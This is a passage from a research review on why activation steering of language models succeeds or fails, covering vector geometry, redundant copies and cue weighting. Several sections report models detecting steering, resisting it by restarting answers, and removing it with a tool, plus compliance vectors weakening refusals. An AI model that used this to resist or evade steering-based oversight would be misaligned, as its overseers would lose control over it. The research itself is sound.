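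Even in the hard datasets, Braun separated the two groups almost completely along a different direction that also accounted for their spread. Averaging may therefore have picked the wrong direction. But the test used 1,000 activations with 4,096 numbers each, and with so few points in so many dimensions, some flat boundary will almost always separate any two groups. The test would need to be repeated on activations not used to choose the direction.

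In *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026) extended the analysis to six models and 38 datasets. They defined steerability as the slope of the log-odds against the dose. Their best predictor of it was a signal-to-noise ratio, the squared length of the steering vector divided by the total variance within the two groups, which had a correlation of 0.76 with steerability. They also generated artificial activations with a known concept direction. In these, the ratio closely tracked how well averaging recovered that direction (a rank correlation of 0.91) but was only weakly related to how many other features were active.

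This fits the idea that steering works when averaging finds the right direction. However, the artificial data contained only one right direction, so it could not show what happens when a concept has several. All of these results are also correlations, and as Braun notes, agreement and steerability could both result from the model having a coherent linear representation of the behaviour.

### Bad training pairs

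Some directions are contaminated by bad training pairs. If 30% of the pairs have their labels swapped, the average keeps its direction but shrinks to 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 of its length. *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering* (2026) found that pairs that show another behaviour do more damage, because they also rotate the vector towards that behaviour.

Honest training data can also contain outliers. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) computed a separate direction from each of five pairs of prompts and dropped those that were inconsistent with the rest. The cleaned vector won 67% of comparisons at the same layer and dose, and produced more coherent text. But a pilot test indicated this treatment for only 6 of 60 combinations of model and concept, so outliers are unlikely to explain most failures.

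### Why one vector suits some inputs and not others

*The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* locates the problem in the geometry of the activations instead of in the training data. A model represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so their directions must overlap, and moving along one changes others. For any given input, the ideal edit runs from its activation to that of a fluent output expressing the concept. This line is the axis of an imaginary cylinder around the input. An actual steering vector splits into

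v = v_axis + v_⊥ + ε

where v_axis lies along the axis, v_⊥ lies in a plane perpendicular to it, and ε is a remainder with little effect. The angle of v_⊥ within the plane determines whether it adds more of the target concept or more of its competitors. Angles at which the target wins form a "sensitive sector".

Two vectors could each have a component of length 3 along the ideal edit and a perpendicular component of length 2, with the perpendicular components pointing in opposite directions. Both would have a cosine of 3/√13 ≈ 0.83 with the ideal edit, but one might bring out the concept at a low steering strength while the other suppresses it.

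Experiments with 100 concepts in Gemma-2B and Llama-2-7B support part of this account. Shrinking the perpendicular part delayed the concept's appearance but kept the text coherent at higher doses. The other main test compared pairs of inputs. If the ideal edit determined where the sensitive sector lies, inputs with similar ideal edits should start to express the concept at similar doses, but the correlation was −0.034.

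A correlation near zero is weak evidence for sectors in particular. The dose at which a concept first appears also depends on how strongly the prompt favours something else, and two inputs can differ in that while sharing an ideal edit, so the same scatter would occur if the additive view were correct. The result also does not contradict Bhattarai and Alhanai, who predicted averages over whole datasets, not the response of a single input.

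### Angle and length

Part of the variation between inputs may come from the dose. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, treat steering as two operations, turning an activation towards the concept direction and changing its length. They write the steered activation as

h′ = β·r·(γ·d + √(1 − γ²)·v)

where r is the original length, d is the concept direction, and v is a vector of length one that points along the part of the activation perpendicular to d. The cosine with the concept direction is γ, and β stretches or shrinks the result.

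Ordinary steering changes an activation's length and direction at once, by amounts that depend on the activation. Suppose two activations are perpendicular to d and have lengths of 10 and 20. Adding a dose of 10 along d turns the first by 45°, giving it a cosine of 0.71 with d, but turns the second by only 27°, giving it a cosine of 0.45. Using the same dose for every token therefore steers some tokens more strongly than others. Activation lengths vary much more in Gemma models than in most Llama and Qwen models.

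Across seven models and four datasets on truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity, classifiers identified the concept about as well from an activation's direction alone as from the whole activation, but did little better than chance from its length alone. Length mainly affected fluency. At γ = 0.7, making activations 20% longer improved perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text) by a factor of about 1.8, while the effect on the target behaviour changed by no more than about 2.5 percentage points.

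Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that strong steering at a fixed length displaces other information. At γ = 0.7, the part of the activation perpendicular to d has √(1 − 0.49) = 71% of the total length, and stretching the activation by 20% raises that to 86% of the original length. Anything the model stores in that part shrinks with it, including copies of the original answer. So a large rotation could succeed partly by weakening the competing evidence at the same position.

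### Curved concepts and activations outside the normal range

Some concepts do not lie along a line. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. The average activations for the seven answers formed a loop in calendar order. No single direction corresponds to "later" everywhere on a loop. A vector that moves Monday towards Tuesday points roughly backwards on the opposite side, so adding it there would have the reverse of the intended effect, even if the model held no redundant copies of the day.

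Wurgaft and colleagues moved the activation from one day of the week to another along a straight line and along the fitted curve. If the days were evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, the midpoint of the straight line from Tuesday to Friday would be only 0.22 from the centre, far from both Wednesday and Thursday. In the model, following the curve shifted probability smoothly through the days in between. Following the straight line made probability jump between days that were not neighbours, and near the midpoint an unrelated token sometimes became more likely than any day. Both paths end at the same activation, so curvature explains odd results at intermediate doses better than a complete failure to reach the target.

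*Curveball Steering* (2026) varied the curvature of artificial data. Straight-line steering worked on gently curved surfaces but broke down on sharply curved ones, and larger doses made it worse by moving points further from the surface. In the persona experiments, doses may have been useful only within a limited range for a similar reason. Xu and colleagues base their decay factor on the same idea, but don't assume any particular shape for the region covered in training.

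A concept can also be present in a form that averaging misses. Across 24 binary concepts, Billa found that steering worked best where a linear readout could recover the concept in the model's output space, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.90. Difference-of-means steering failed where only a non-linear classifier could recover the concept.

### The spread across models

*Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest survey of reliability, covering up to 36 models from 14 families. It tested three methods, none of which was difference-of-means steering. DoLa contrasts the next-token predictions of early and late layers, and it clearly improved truthfulness only in the first Llama model and Pythia. The other two methods, function vectors and task vectors, are meant to replace the examples in a prompt. A function vector is the sum of the average outputs of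 the attention heads that matter most for a task, and a task vector is a whole activation recorded from a prompt with examples.

Da Silva and colleagues applied these vectors to prompts without examples, on 11 tasks such as naming antonyms or capital cities. They compared the resulting accuracy with each model's accuracy when the prompt included five examples.

| Method | Model-task pairs reaching half of five-example accuracy | Pairs reaching 90% of it |
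|---|---|---|
| Function vectors, default settings | 47% | 20% |
| Function vectors, best settings found | 76% | 52% |
| Task vectors | 69% | 35% |

The vectors often failed even though these prompts contained no conflicting examples that the model could rely on instead. Changing the strength and the number of heads, but not the prompts, more than doubled the share of function vectors that reached 90%. Both results favour the third view, although taking the best of many settings will overstate the improvement somewhat.

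For capital cities in Mistral-7B, however, the function vector did nothing until it included 128 heads, and it kept improving up to 512, half the heads in the model. This points toward the second view, which would lead us to expect information to be spread that widely.

### Changing the direction but not the evidence

The third view can be tested against the second by steering with a better direction at the same position while leaving the competing evidence in the prompt. This should restore control if the original direction was at fault, but make little difference if later layers are reading copies of the information elsewhere.

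*Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) comes closest to testing this. The researchers gave models prompts with three examples of one task, such as naming antonyms, then two of English-to-French translation, and then a new word. Without steering, the models tended to translate the new word. The researchers tried to steer them back to the first task with two kinds of vector, the function vector and what they call a concept vector. The concept vector comes from heads whose outputs are similar whenever the task is the same, whether the examples are in English, in French or in multiple-choice form.

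For the word "salty", Llama-3.1-70B gave a probability of 49% to the start of the French translation and 2% to "sweet". The table shows which token's probability rose most with steering towards antonyms, and by how many percentage points.

| Format the vector came from | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| English | "sweet", +56 | "sweet", +49 |
| French | start of a French antonym, +31 | "sweet", +54 |
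| Multiple choice | opening bracket, +53 | "sweet", +35 |

The multiple-choice function vector mostly carried the format of its training prompts. A vector from different heads, computed from the same multiple-choice prompts, raised "sweet" to about 37%. The translation examples were in the prompt every time, so an experimenter who had tried only the first vector could have wrongly concluded that these examples had overridden the steering.

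This is good evidence that a faulty direction can look like an override, but it comes from one word in one model, at the layers where each vector worked best. On average, concept vectors produced smaller gains than function vectors in the matching format. The prompts also contained antonym examples, which already gave some support to the steered answer. Without any examples, concept vectors had almost no effect. That could mean they only amplify what the prompt already supports, but adding a fixed amount to the log-odds would look similar. The rise from 2% to 37% is a shift of about 3.4 in log-odds, and the same shift would raise an answer from 0.1% to only 3%.

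### Telling a faulty direction from a redundant cue

A concept spread over several directions can also produce low agreement among training differences, so low agreement alone doesn't show that the chosen direction is at fault. If each training pair changes only one of k perpendicular directions, and all k are equally common, every difference has a cosine of 1/√k with the average. Sixteen directions would give a cosine of 0.25, about the level of Braun's least steerable datasets.

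If every training pair changes two strictly redundant copies together, the differences are all multiples of (1, 1) and agree perfectly. Low agreement therefore suggests that different inputs use different directions or that the differences are noisy, not that each input has spare copies. Comparing the training differences can help distinguish these two explanations, because several directions produce distinct groups and noise does not. *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* (2026) starts from such groups and blends their directions to suit each input, while *IDEEA* (2026) picks one direction per input. If methods like these restore control where a single averaged direction failed, the failure came from the averaging.

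Comparing finished steering vectors is less informative. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that adding a component that later layers ignore changes a vector without changing its effect, at least for small edits. Two vectors with low cosine similarity may therefore have the same effect.

For copies at the same position, the two views can describe the same fact. In Jiang's two-number example, a direction along the first number alone is a poor choice because it misses the redundant copy. The views differ when the other copy is at a different position or a later layer writes it again, because no direction at the edited position can change that copy. In those cases, the experiments below should give different results.

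| Experiment on a failed edit | If the direction is at fault | If untouched copies restore the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Use a better direction at the same position | Control returns | Little changes |
| Replace the whole activation there with one from a run that gave the intended answer | Control returns | Little changes |
| Make the same edit at the other positions that hold the information | Little changes | Control returns |
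| Remove the competing evidence from the prompt and measure the shift in log-odds | The shift stays small | The shift grows |

Replacing the whole activation is the cleanest of these tests because it does not require choosing a direction. In the scrambled-translation experiment of Shih and colleagues, copying in the correct state at a single layer had almost no effect, so the information at that layer was not enough to restore the task, whatever direction it lay along. Removing evidence is the hardest test to interpret because a direction's meaning can change with the context. An experimenter would have to recompute the direction with the evidence present and check whether the new one works.

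## Fourth view: models notice the disturbance and correct it

On the fourth view, a model detects that its processing has been disturbed and counteracts the disturbance. The second view also predicts that the original behaviour will return, but because the edit missed some copies of the information, not because the interference itself triggered a correction.

Most of the evidence comes from models that break off in the middle of an answer and start again. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models 38 practical questions, such as how to add two fractions or organise a closet, while steering them towards an unrelated topic. The steering directions came from sparse autoencoder features. The researchers excluded features that the question would activate anyway, and abstract features, whose influence on a text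 is hard to spot. They set the steering strength for each feature so that first attempts scored about 30 out of 100 for relevance. Another language model scored the attempts, and counted a new one only where the text explicitly started over.

In one case, Llama-3.3-70B was asked to explain how to calculate probability while steering pushed it towards body positions. It wrote about standing, sitting and lying, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and explained probability. The first attempt scored 0 and the second 75. The steering was still active during the second attempt, which included a stray reference to Snell's law from optics. Steering resistance is this return to the original task while steering continues.

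When steered, Llama-3.3-70B started over in 7.4% of about 4,900 answers. The new attempt was better in about half of these, so the model recovered in 3.8% of all answers. The recovery rate was below 1% in Llama-3.1-8B and the Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. Without steering, no model started over in 7,892 answers. Directions taken from Wikipedia article titles gave almost the same recovery rate in Llama-3.3-70B, 3.6% of 278 answers, so the effect does not depend on sparse autoencoders.

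The comparison between models has more confounds than the comparison with no steering. McKenzie and colleagues steered Llama-3.3-70B at layer 33 of 80, which they chose because it gave clearer results, and Llama-3.1-8B at layer 19 of 32. The large model therefore had more than 45 later layers in which to respond, while the small one had about a dozen. The two models also differ in training.

The count also misses any recovery that the model does not state explicitly. According to *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), reasoning models sometimes correct themselves without saying so, and adding or subtracting a "critique vector" strengthens or weakens this ability. McKenzie and colleagues tried a second judge to detect gradual recovery, but dropped it after a human gave the answers it had rated highest an average of 3.3 out of 10, where the judge had given 8.2.

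### What sets off the correction

A model that starts over may have detected the change in its activations, or it may have read what it had just written. To distinguish these explanations, McKenzie and colleagues took the first 500 to 2,000 characters of steered, off-topic answers and had Llama-3.3-70B continue them without steering. It corrected itself in 7.0% to 13.5% of cases, depending on the length of the opening, and about 95% of the corrections improved the answer. In steered runs on the same questions, it corrected itself 2% to 3% of the time, and about half of those corrections improved the answer.

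The off-topic text is therefore enough to trigger a correction, and steering seems to make one less likely. The steered figure is somewhat too low for a fair comparison, because the researchers chose questions that produced long off-topic answers, which excluded questions where the model corrected itself early. But three of the four unsteered rates are also above the 7.4% from the main experiment. The additive view would easily explain this result, since the question and the off-topic text favour a restart, while the steering keeps adding evidence for the wrong topic.

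After the correction, the model stays on topic even though the steering is still active. A relevant sentence makes another relevant one more likely. McKenzie and colleagues tested whether this effect alone could keep the model on topic, using 447 cases where it had recovered. They compared the text after the correction with steered text that followed a relevant passage of similar length the model had written without steering.

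| Text produced under steering | Mean relevance score |
|---|---|
| With no earlier text to continue | 8.7 |
| After a relevant passage written without steering | 30.4 |
| After the model's own correction | 54.5 |

Relevant text accounts for a little less than half of the improvement. The rest might come from an internal mechanism that suppresses the steering, but the wording of the correction could also matter. A sentence like "I got off track" gives the model more information about what to write next than an ordinary paragraph does.

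Selection could also explain part of the remainder. The 447 recoveries were already successes when the researchers picked them, whereas the other two conditions used new text regardless of its quality. A fairer test would cut each answer just after the corrective phrase, generate many new continuations under steering, and score all of them.

The most direct evidence for an internal mechanism comes from 26 features whose activity differed between answers paired with the right question and those paired with the wrong one. Setting these features to zero reduced the recovery rate from 3.8% to 2.8%, or from about 185 to 137 recoveries in samples of nearly 4,900 answers. Zeroing random features with similar activity gave a recovery rate of 4.2%, so the reduction was specific to the chosen set.

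Still, nearly three quarters of the recoveries remained, and it is unclear what the 26 features do. About half were no more active on off-topic text than on relevant text. Some have labels about hesitation or correcting a mistake, so zeroing the features could make the model less likely to write "wait" without making it worse at detecting a problem. On 20 new questions, recoveries fell from 12 to 9, with about 240 answers in each condition, which is too few recoveries to be informative.

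Starting over and answering well under steering also appear to be separate abilities. An instruction to stop and return to the question after drifting off topic raised Llama-3.3-70B's rate of new attempts from 7.4% to 31.7%, but about half of those attempts still failed to improve the answer. Training Llama-3.1-8B on examples of self-correction also led to more attempts without raising the success rate.

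An unsteered prompt could explain some of the recoveries. McKenzie and colleagues describe steering every token "during generation", which implies that they did not steer the question, although their equation adds the vector at every token position. If they did not steer it, the question was an untouched cue like those in the second view. Steering the question as well would test this explanation. A drop in recoveries would suggest that the model had been relying on the unsteered question. Even in that test, the layers below the steered one would process the question as usual.

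### Detecting steering without resisting it

If models correct a disturbance because they notice it, a model that notices more should resist more. In *Steering Awareness*, Rivera and Africa (2025) trained seven models to report whether someone had added a vector to their activations, and which concept it represented. On 121 concepts not in the training data, the best model, Qwen 2.5 32B, went from detecting 7.9% of the vectors to 95.5%, and it named the right concept 71.2% of the time. None of the trained models reported a vector when there was none.

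Rivera and Africa then steered five of the models towards wrong answers on 150 factual questions. All five were easier to steer after the training. Averaged over six doses, Gemma 2 9B gave the intended wrong answer 14% of the time before training and 40% after. The smallest increase was in Qwen 2.5 7B, from 24% to 29%.

Part of the difference arose because the original models sometimes became incoherent, which looked like resistance. At the highest dose, 55% of the answers from the original Qwen 2.5 32B were incoherent, so they could not count as the intended wrong answer. The trained version stayed fluent but was often wrong.

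The other test used harmful requests and a vector that promotes compliance. Here too, the trained Qwen 2.5 32B complied more often at every steering strength, but the training had already weakened its refusals.

| Qwen 2.5 32B | Compliance without steering | Compliance at the highest dose | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1% | 19% | 3.1 |
| Trained to detect steering | 23% | 55% | 1.4 |

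On the log-odds scale, steering moved the trained model less than the original. This is weak evidence of resistance, because the 1% is a single answer out of only 100 requests, and the vector came from the original model and may have suited it better. The smaller shift does suggest that much of the extra compliance came from fine-tuning and not from greater sensitivity to steering. The two tests show that a model can detect steering almost perfectly and still follow it.

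In the trained Gemma 2 9B, the change caused by the added vector turned gradually towards one shared direction through the later layers, and its cosine similarity with that direction rose from about 0.2 to about 0.75. The model's report depends on this direction, but Rivera and Africa suggest that the signal does not feed back into the processing that produces other answers. The model also did not detect 94% of random vectors of the same length, and it missed most concept vectors whose directions were unlike those in training.

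Models without this training detect steering less reliably. In the standard test, from *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Lindsey told models that a researcher might inject a "thought" and asked whether they detected one. According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials, with almost no false alarms.

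Even a correct report may not mean that the model detected a change to its activations. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) added trials that left the model's activations alone but told it in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B often classed these trials as injected thoughts. Even with "manipulated prompt" as a separate answer, the models could not tell these trials from real injections. They may be responding to anything unusual in the text or their activations, which would fit the corrections that Llama-3.3-70B made without steering.

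Work on still larger models has also mostly concerned detection. *Latent Introspection* (2026) reports that Lederman and Mahowald found signs of detection in the middle layers of Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, and that the late layers suppressed these signs. A signal that disappears before the output is unlikely to produce the explicit corrections seen in Llama-3.3-70B's responses, though it could still affect the model's processing before it disappears.

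In *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026), OLMo-2-32B could use a tool that removed the steering. It used the tool on about 35% of turns under strong steering towards negative valence, 4% to 5% under positive steering, and about 7% under steering in a random direction. The response depended on what the direction represented, since a general reaction to being disturbed would have produced similar rates in all three cases. A negative state could prompt a reset without the model detecting that anyone had caused it.

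### Are larger models harder to steer?

*Steering Might Stop Working Soon*, a 2026 blog post, argues that resistance to steering will become a wider problem as models improve. If steering is too weak, the model recovers, and if it is too strong, the model loses its abilities, so steering is useful only at strengths in between. The post predicts that more capable models will better understand the text they have produced, which would raise the minimum effective strength. If the range keeps narrowing, eventually no strength will work.

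The author had Claude run a small test on Gemma 3 models of different sizes. Claude asked them what type of bird a caracara is (it is a falcon) while a steering vector pushed them towards "owl", and used five simple Python problems to measure the damage to other abilities. Small models answered "owl" at steering strengths that left their coding mostly intact, but the larger ones became incoherent before they gave the wrong answer. On two further questions, tried only on the three smaller models, the range of strengths that changed the answer without much damage to coding also narrowed as the models got larger.

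The post treats this as a warning sign that calls for better experiments. It notes that steering worked less well than expected overall, perhaps because of the author's inexperience, and that a well-known fact may be an unusually hard target. The false fact was a stand-in for a model's belief about whether it is being tested. The vector was also a questionable choice. It was the difference between "owl" and "hawk", both wrong answers, so it had no particular tendency to weaken "falcon".

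Commenters recommended steering at more layers, using better vectors and asking more varied questions. One suggested that larger models have more complex activation patterns, so adding a straight vector pushes their activations outside the normal range. That would be a case of the third view. Another had tested a different method, based on the model's weights, on Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 12 billion parameters and saw no clear limit. A third commenter attributed steering resistance to self-repair.

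In the comments, the author attributed this to larger models recalling facts through circuits that are more redundant and spread over more layers. This explanation is simpler than the fourth view because it doesn't require the model to detect the disturbance. The vector only has to outweigh the combined contributions of more layers to the right answer.

The claim that larger models resist steering also has an earlier source. Ali, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*, steered Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters towards and away from refusal. They found that the peak effect fell with size and fitted this curve:

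y = 0.081 + 2.4 × e^(−0.42x)

where y is the peak effect and x is the number of parameters in billions. The curve gives 0.21 for the smallest model, 0.09 for the middle one and 0.08 for the largest. Nearly all of the decline is between 7 and 13 billion parameters, and a curve with three fitted constants would match almost any steady decline across three models. Ali and colleagues suggest that larger models "drown out" the vector through more downstream computation, but they did not test this.

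The way steering strength is measured can create an apparent trend across models. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) steered 17 models with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters towards concepts such as Paris. In the Qwen3 models, adding each raw difference of means at the same setting made larger models look easier to steer. But at that setting, the length of the added vector ranged from 12% to 27% of the activation's length, depending on the model.

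When Wu and colleagues set the dose as a fraction of the activation's length and chose the layer and dose using separate concepts, the trend with model size was no longer significant. The effect rose by 0.31 in log-probability difference for each doubling of model size, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.11 to 0.73. Steering had a significant effect at every size. In the Pythia models, Billa found that the number of steerable concepts grew from 5 of 23 at 160 million parameters to 9 of 23 at 6.9 billion, levelling off from 2.8 billion.

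These results may be consistent with the Gemma 3 test. Wu and colleagues used neutral prompts, which gave the model no strong reason to write about any one topic, while the caracara question has a right answer that larger models are likely to know better. Size might therefore make steering harder only when the steering has to override an answer the model already favors. On the additive view, the shift in log-odds would be the same, but the margin it had to overcome would be larger. Researchers could test this by steering the same models with the same vectors on neutral prompts and on questions with known answers, and recording the log-odds in both.

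They would also need a better measure of the useful range than five coding problems. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, accepts a dose only if accuracy on each of three standard benchmarks falls by no more than a fixed amount, then checks the chosen dose on new data. Of the chosen doses, 37.5% passed both the behaviour and accuracy checks with a limit of one percentage point, and 72.7% did with a limit of three. All four models had 7 or 8 billion parameters, so the results don't show the effect of size, but the same procedure would work on models of different sizes.

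Llama-3.3-70B, the model with the most steering resistance, can still be steered usefully. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), steering restored honest and helpful behaviour in this model and in Qwen3.6-27B after a system prompt had told them to behave badly. A competing cue in the prompt, in this case an explicit instruction, therefore does not always override steering in large models.

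### Why recovery peaks at middling doses

McKenzie and colleagues also tried ten steering strengths on Llama-3.3-70B, from well below their usual level to well above it. The model recovered most often slightly below that level, in 1.0% of answers. This is lower than the 3.8% in the main experiment because they applied each strength to all features alike, so it was too weak for some and too strong for others. With about 226 answers at each strength, 1.0% is only about two answers, so the exact position of the peak is uncertain.

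Recovery rates can peak at a medium dose because weak steering leaves little to correct and strong steering leaves the model unable to write a coherent correction. For example, suppose a low dose derails 10% of answers and the model corrects 20% of those, a medium dose derails 60% and it corrects 10%, and a high dose derails all of them and it corrects 1%. The model then recovers in 2%, 6% and 1% of all answers. Strong steering also causes problems in experiments on detection. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026), answers became less coherent as the dose grew, which limited the doses the researchers could analyse.

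Causal inference in perception also produces a rise and fall, but in the altered cue's influence, which falls as the conflict grows and the observer increasingly ignores the cue. If a language model did this, its resistance should keep growing as steering gets stronger, and its first attempts should become more relevant again when steering is very strong. In McKenzie and colleagues' experiment, strong steering led to repetitive text instead.

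Wu and colleagues' curve is a closer match because it shows the influence of steering itself. As steering strength increased, the effect on the target concept rose, peaked at low to intermediate strengths and then declined. They attribute the decline to damaged model output, and the loss of control at high strengths in the persona experiments has a similar explanation. The curve's shape cannot show whether the model is discounting the steered activation or failing to process it.

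The two explanations predict different outputs beyond the peak. If the model discounts the steered activation, the original answer should return to near its usual probability. If steering has damaged the model's processing, probability should spread to unrelated tokens, and performance on other tasks should fall.

Another test would keep the steering dose fixed and change how much the other cues conflict with it. An experimenter could add a passage that supports the steered answer, then measure how much steering shifts the log-odds with and without the passage. Under causal inference, steering should shift them more with the passage, because the passage brings the other cues closer to the steered one. If the steering instead causes damage that depends only on the dose, the shift would be just as small with the passage as without it.

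Both tests should use the first token of the answer, because at that point the model has not yet written any off-topic text to react to.

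## Do models weight cues by their reliability?

All four views can explain why an edit changes an answer too little. The perceptual models also predict a cue's influence from its reliability before anyone edits it. If language models don't weight cues by their reliability, the perceptual models add little to a plain sum with fitted weights.

The best tests use vision-language models, which accept both images and text. An experimenter can blur the image or garble the text by a known amount, much as Ernst and Banks scattered their dots, and see which one the model follows.

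### A passage against an image

*Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers* (Barua, Mahowald and Rudman, 2026) uses 2,765 questions, each with a passage and an image that support different answers. For "What color is the sky?", the passage describes a gray, overcast sky and the image shows a clear blue one. The questions came from three datasets: DocVQA (scanned documents), VQAv2 (photographs) and RealworldQA (real-world scenes). The researchers blurred each image and replaced between none and all of the passage's words with random ones, using six levels of each, so every question had a 6 by 6 grid of conditions.

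They recorded the log-odds of the passage's answer against the image's answer in four open-weight models. The question alone gave the prior. The passage alone, minus the prior, gave the text evidence e_T, and the image alone, minus the prior, gave the image evidence e_V. On average e_V is negative, because the image favours the other answer. Their rule for the log-odds with both sources present is

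s = β_T·e_T + β_V·e_V + prior

A cue's reliability affects the size of its evidence term, so blurring an image makes e_V smaller. The weights β_T and β_V stay the same at every level of degradation. For an ideal observer with independent cues, both weights equal 1, which gives the log-odds sum for cue combination. The ratio β_T/β_V measures integration bias, a tendency to give one kind of source more weight than its evidence warrants.

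Barua and colleagues fitted the two weights on the 11 conditions where at most one source was degraded. They then predicted the log-odds on new questions in the 25 conditions where both were degraded. The table gives R², the share of the variance in log-odds that each rule explained.

| Rule | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Qwen3.5-4B | Gemma3-4B | GLM-4.6V-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the more confident source only | 0.61 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.59 |
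| Sum, both weights equal to 1 | 0.72 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| Sum, two fitted weights | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| Fitted sum plus an interaction term | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.86 |

The interaction term lets the effect of one source depend on the strength of the other. It improved R² by at most 0.001, which is good evidence that the two contributions add. Bigelow and colleagues did not include such a test in their persona experiments. A random forest, which can fit almost any relationship, improved on the fitted sum by at most 0.015 when both trained on the full grid. The variation that the sum doesn't explain in Gemma therefore probably depends on something the separate measurements don't capture.

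The evidence that models blend the two sources instead of picking one is weaker than the table suggests. The picking rule, which follows the more confident source, has no fitted weights, so it cannot correct for scale. The other rule without fitted weights beats it by only 0.03 to 0.11. A fairer comparison would fit two weights for the picking rule as well.

The weights also carried over to new kinds of degradation. Barua and colleagues blacked out parts of the image and rewrote the passage so that it stayed fluent but supported its answer less and less. In one example, a ski brand went from "clearly visible" to absent. Weights fitted on blur and random words predicted the new results about as well as weights fitted to those results, with R² differing by at most 0.021 for every model. The original weights were fitted without the new data, so they could not have been chosen afterwards to match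 it.

### Following the text while weighting the image more

A model can give images more weight and still side with the text, because the text supplies more evidence. On undegraded RealworldQA questions, Qwen3.5-4B had an average text evidence of 4.77, an average image evidence of −1.65 and a prior of −0.10. Its fitted weights were 0.48 for text and 0.71 for images. Using the unrounded figures, the rule gives

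s = 2.27 − 1.17 − 0.10 = 1.00

or a 73% probability of the passage's answer. The image has about one and a half times the weight of the passage, but the passage supplies nearly three times as much evidence. Swapping the two weights would raise the probability to 92%.

On DocVQA the same model had similar weights, 0.54 and 0.82, but the images were more informative. Their evidence averaged −3.03, against 4.36 for the passages. The contributions nearly canceled, and the passage's answer got 51%. An experimenter who only counted answers might conclude that the model relies on text in one task and not in the other.

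Across all four models and three datasets, undegraded passages supplied 1.4 to 3.8 times as much evidence as images, probably because a passage states the answer and an image needs interpreting. Earlier reports that such models have "blind faith in text" may reflect this difference in evidence. Failed steering is similarly ambiguous, since an unedited copy can override the edit either because it carries strong evidence or because later layers weight it heavily. Only measuring each copy alone would show which.

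The fitted weights ranged from 0.43 to 0.93, so each source had less influence when combined with the other than it had alone. Noise in the measured evidence would lower the fitted weights, and averaging over questions removes much of that noise. When Barua and colleagues fitted the averages, Qwen3.5-4B's image weight on RealworldQA rose from 0.71 to 0.92, but its text weight rose only from 0.48 to 0.58. Noise is therefore unlikely to explain all of the reduction in the text's influence. Since one text weight fitted every level of blur reasonably well, the presence of a second source may be enough to reduce the passage's influence, regardless of how clear the image is.

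### The order of the sources matters

Barua and colleagues always put the image before the passage. Lee, Yoon and Kim (2026) varied the order in *Same Semantics, Different Outcome*. They gave 13 models two passages that contradicted each other and what the model already knew, one as ordinary text and the other as a picture of text. They scored each model from −100 (followed only the text) to +100 (followed only the picture).

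Reversing the order of the picture and the text changed which source 8 of the 13 models favoured on one dataset and 6 on the other. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score went from −69 with the picture first to +74 with the text first. On that dataset, seven of the ten open-weight models favoured whichever source came second.

Changing the order of the sources does not change their content or legibility, so neither reliability nor a fixed preference for text or images can explain these reversals. Some of the integration bias that Barua and colleagues measured may come from the order of the sources in the prompt. Repeating their grid with the passage first would settle this. In steering experiments, it may also matter whether the unedited copies come before or after the edited one.

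### Estimating a quantity from two sources

Tasks with numerical answers come closer to the classic perception experiments. Ma, Wang and Fountas (2025), in *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs*, built BayesBench, a benchmark of four such tasks. Models estimated the position of a marker on a line, the ratio of two line lengths, the straight-line distance between the ends of a winding path, and the duration of a conversation from its transcript. In the first three tasks, the nine models received text, an image or both. Ma and colleagues compared the answers models gave when they had both inputs with the reliability-weighted average of their text-only and image-only answers. They estimated each input's reliability from the variance of a model's answers when it had only that input. A second version of the average also corrected systematic errors and allowed for correlated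 ones.

GPT-5 Mini was among the most accurate models but combined its inputs poorly. On the path task, its error was 0.01 from text alone and 0.2 from the image alone, on a scale where always guessing the middle of the range scores 1. If these errors were pure noise, the text would be 400 times as reliable as the image, and the image should get a weight of about 0.25%. The image still influenced GPT-5 Mini's answers. A weight of 10%, for example, would more than double the error, from 0.010 to 0.022, but the answers would still be very accurate.

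Ma and colleagues also tested whether models adapt in the right direction. Blurring an image, supplying a longer history or warning that the data are noisy should make a model rely more on typical values. Their score for this runs from −15 to 15. GPT-5 Mini scored 11.9, the highest of the nine models, and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite scored 0.7. The score doesn't measure the size of each change, so a model can score well but still be far from the best weights.

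Llama-4 Maverick showed the opposite pattern: its combined answers were more accurate than the reliability-weighted average of its separate ones. It may use one input to help interpret the other, which no fixed-weight average of the separate answers can describe. A random forest predicted its combined answers better than any linear rule did.

Both results come with a caution: the models sampled their answers with some randomness, which pulls the predicted weights towards one half.

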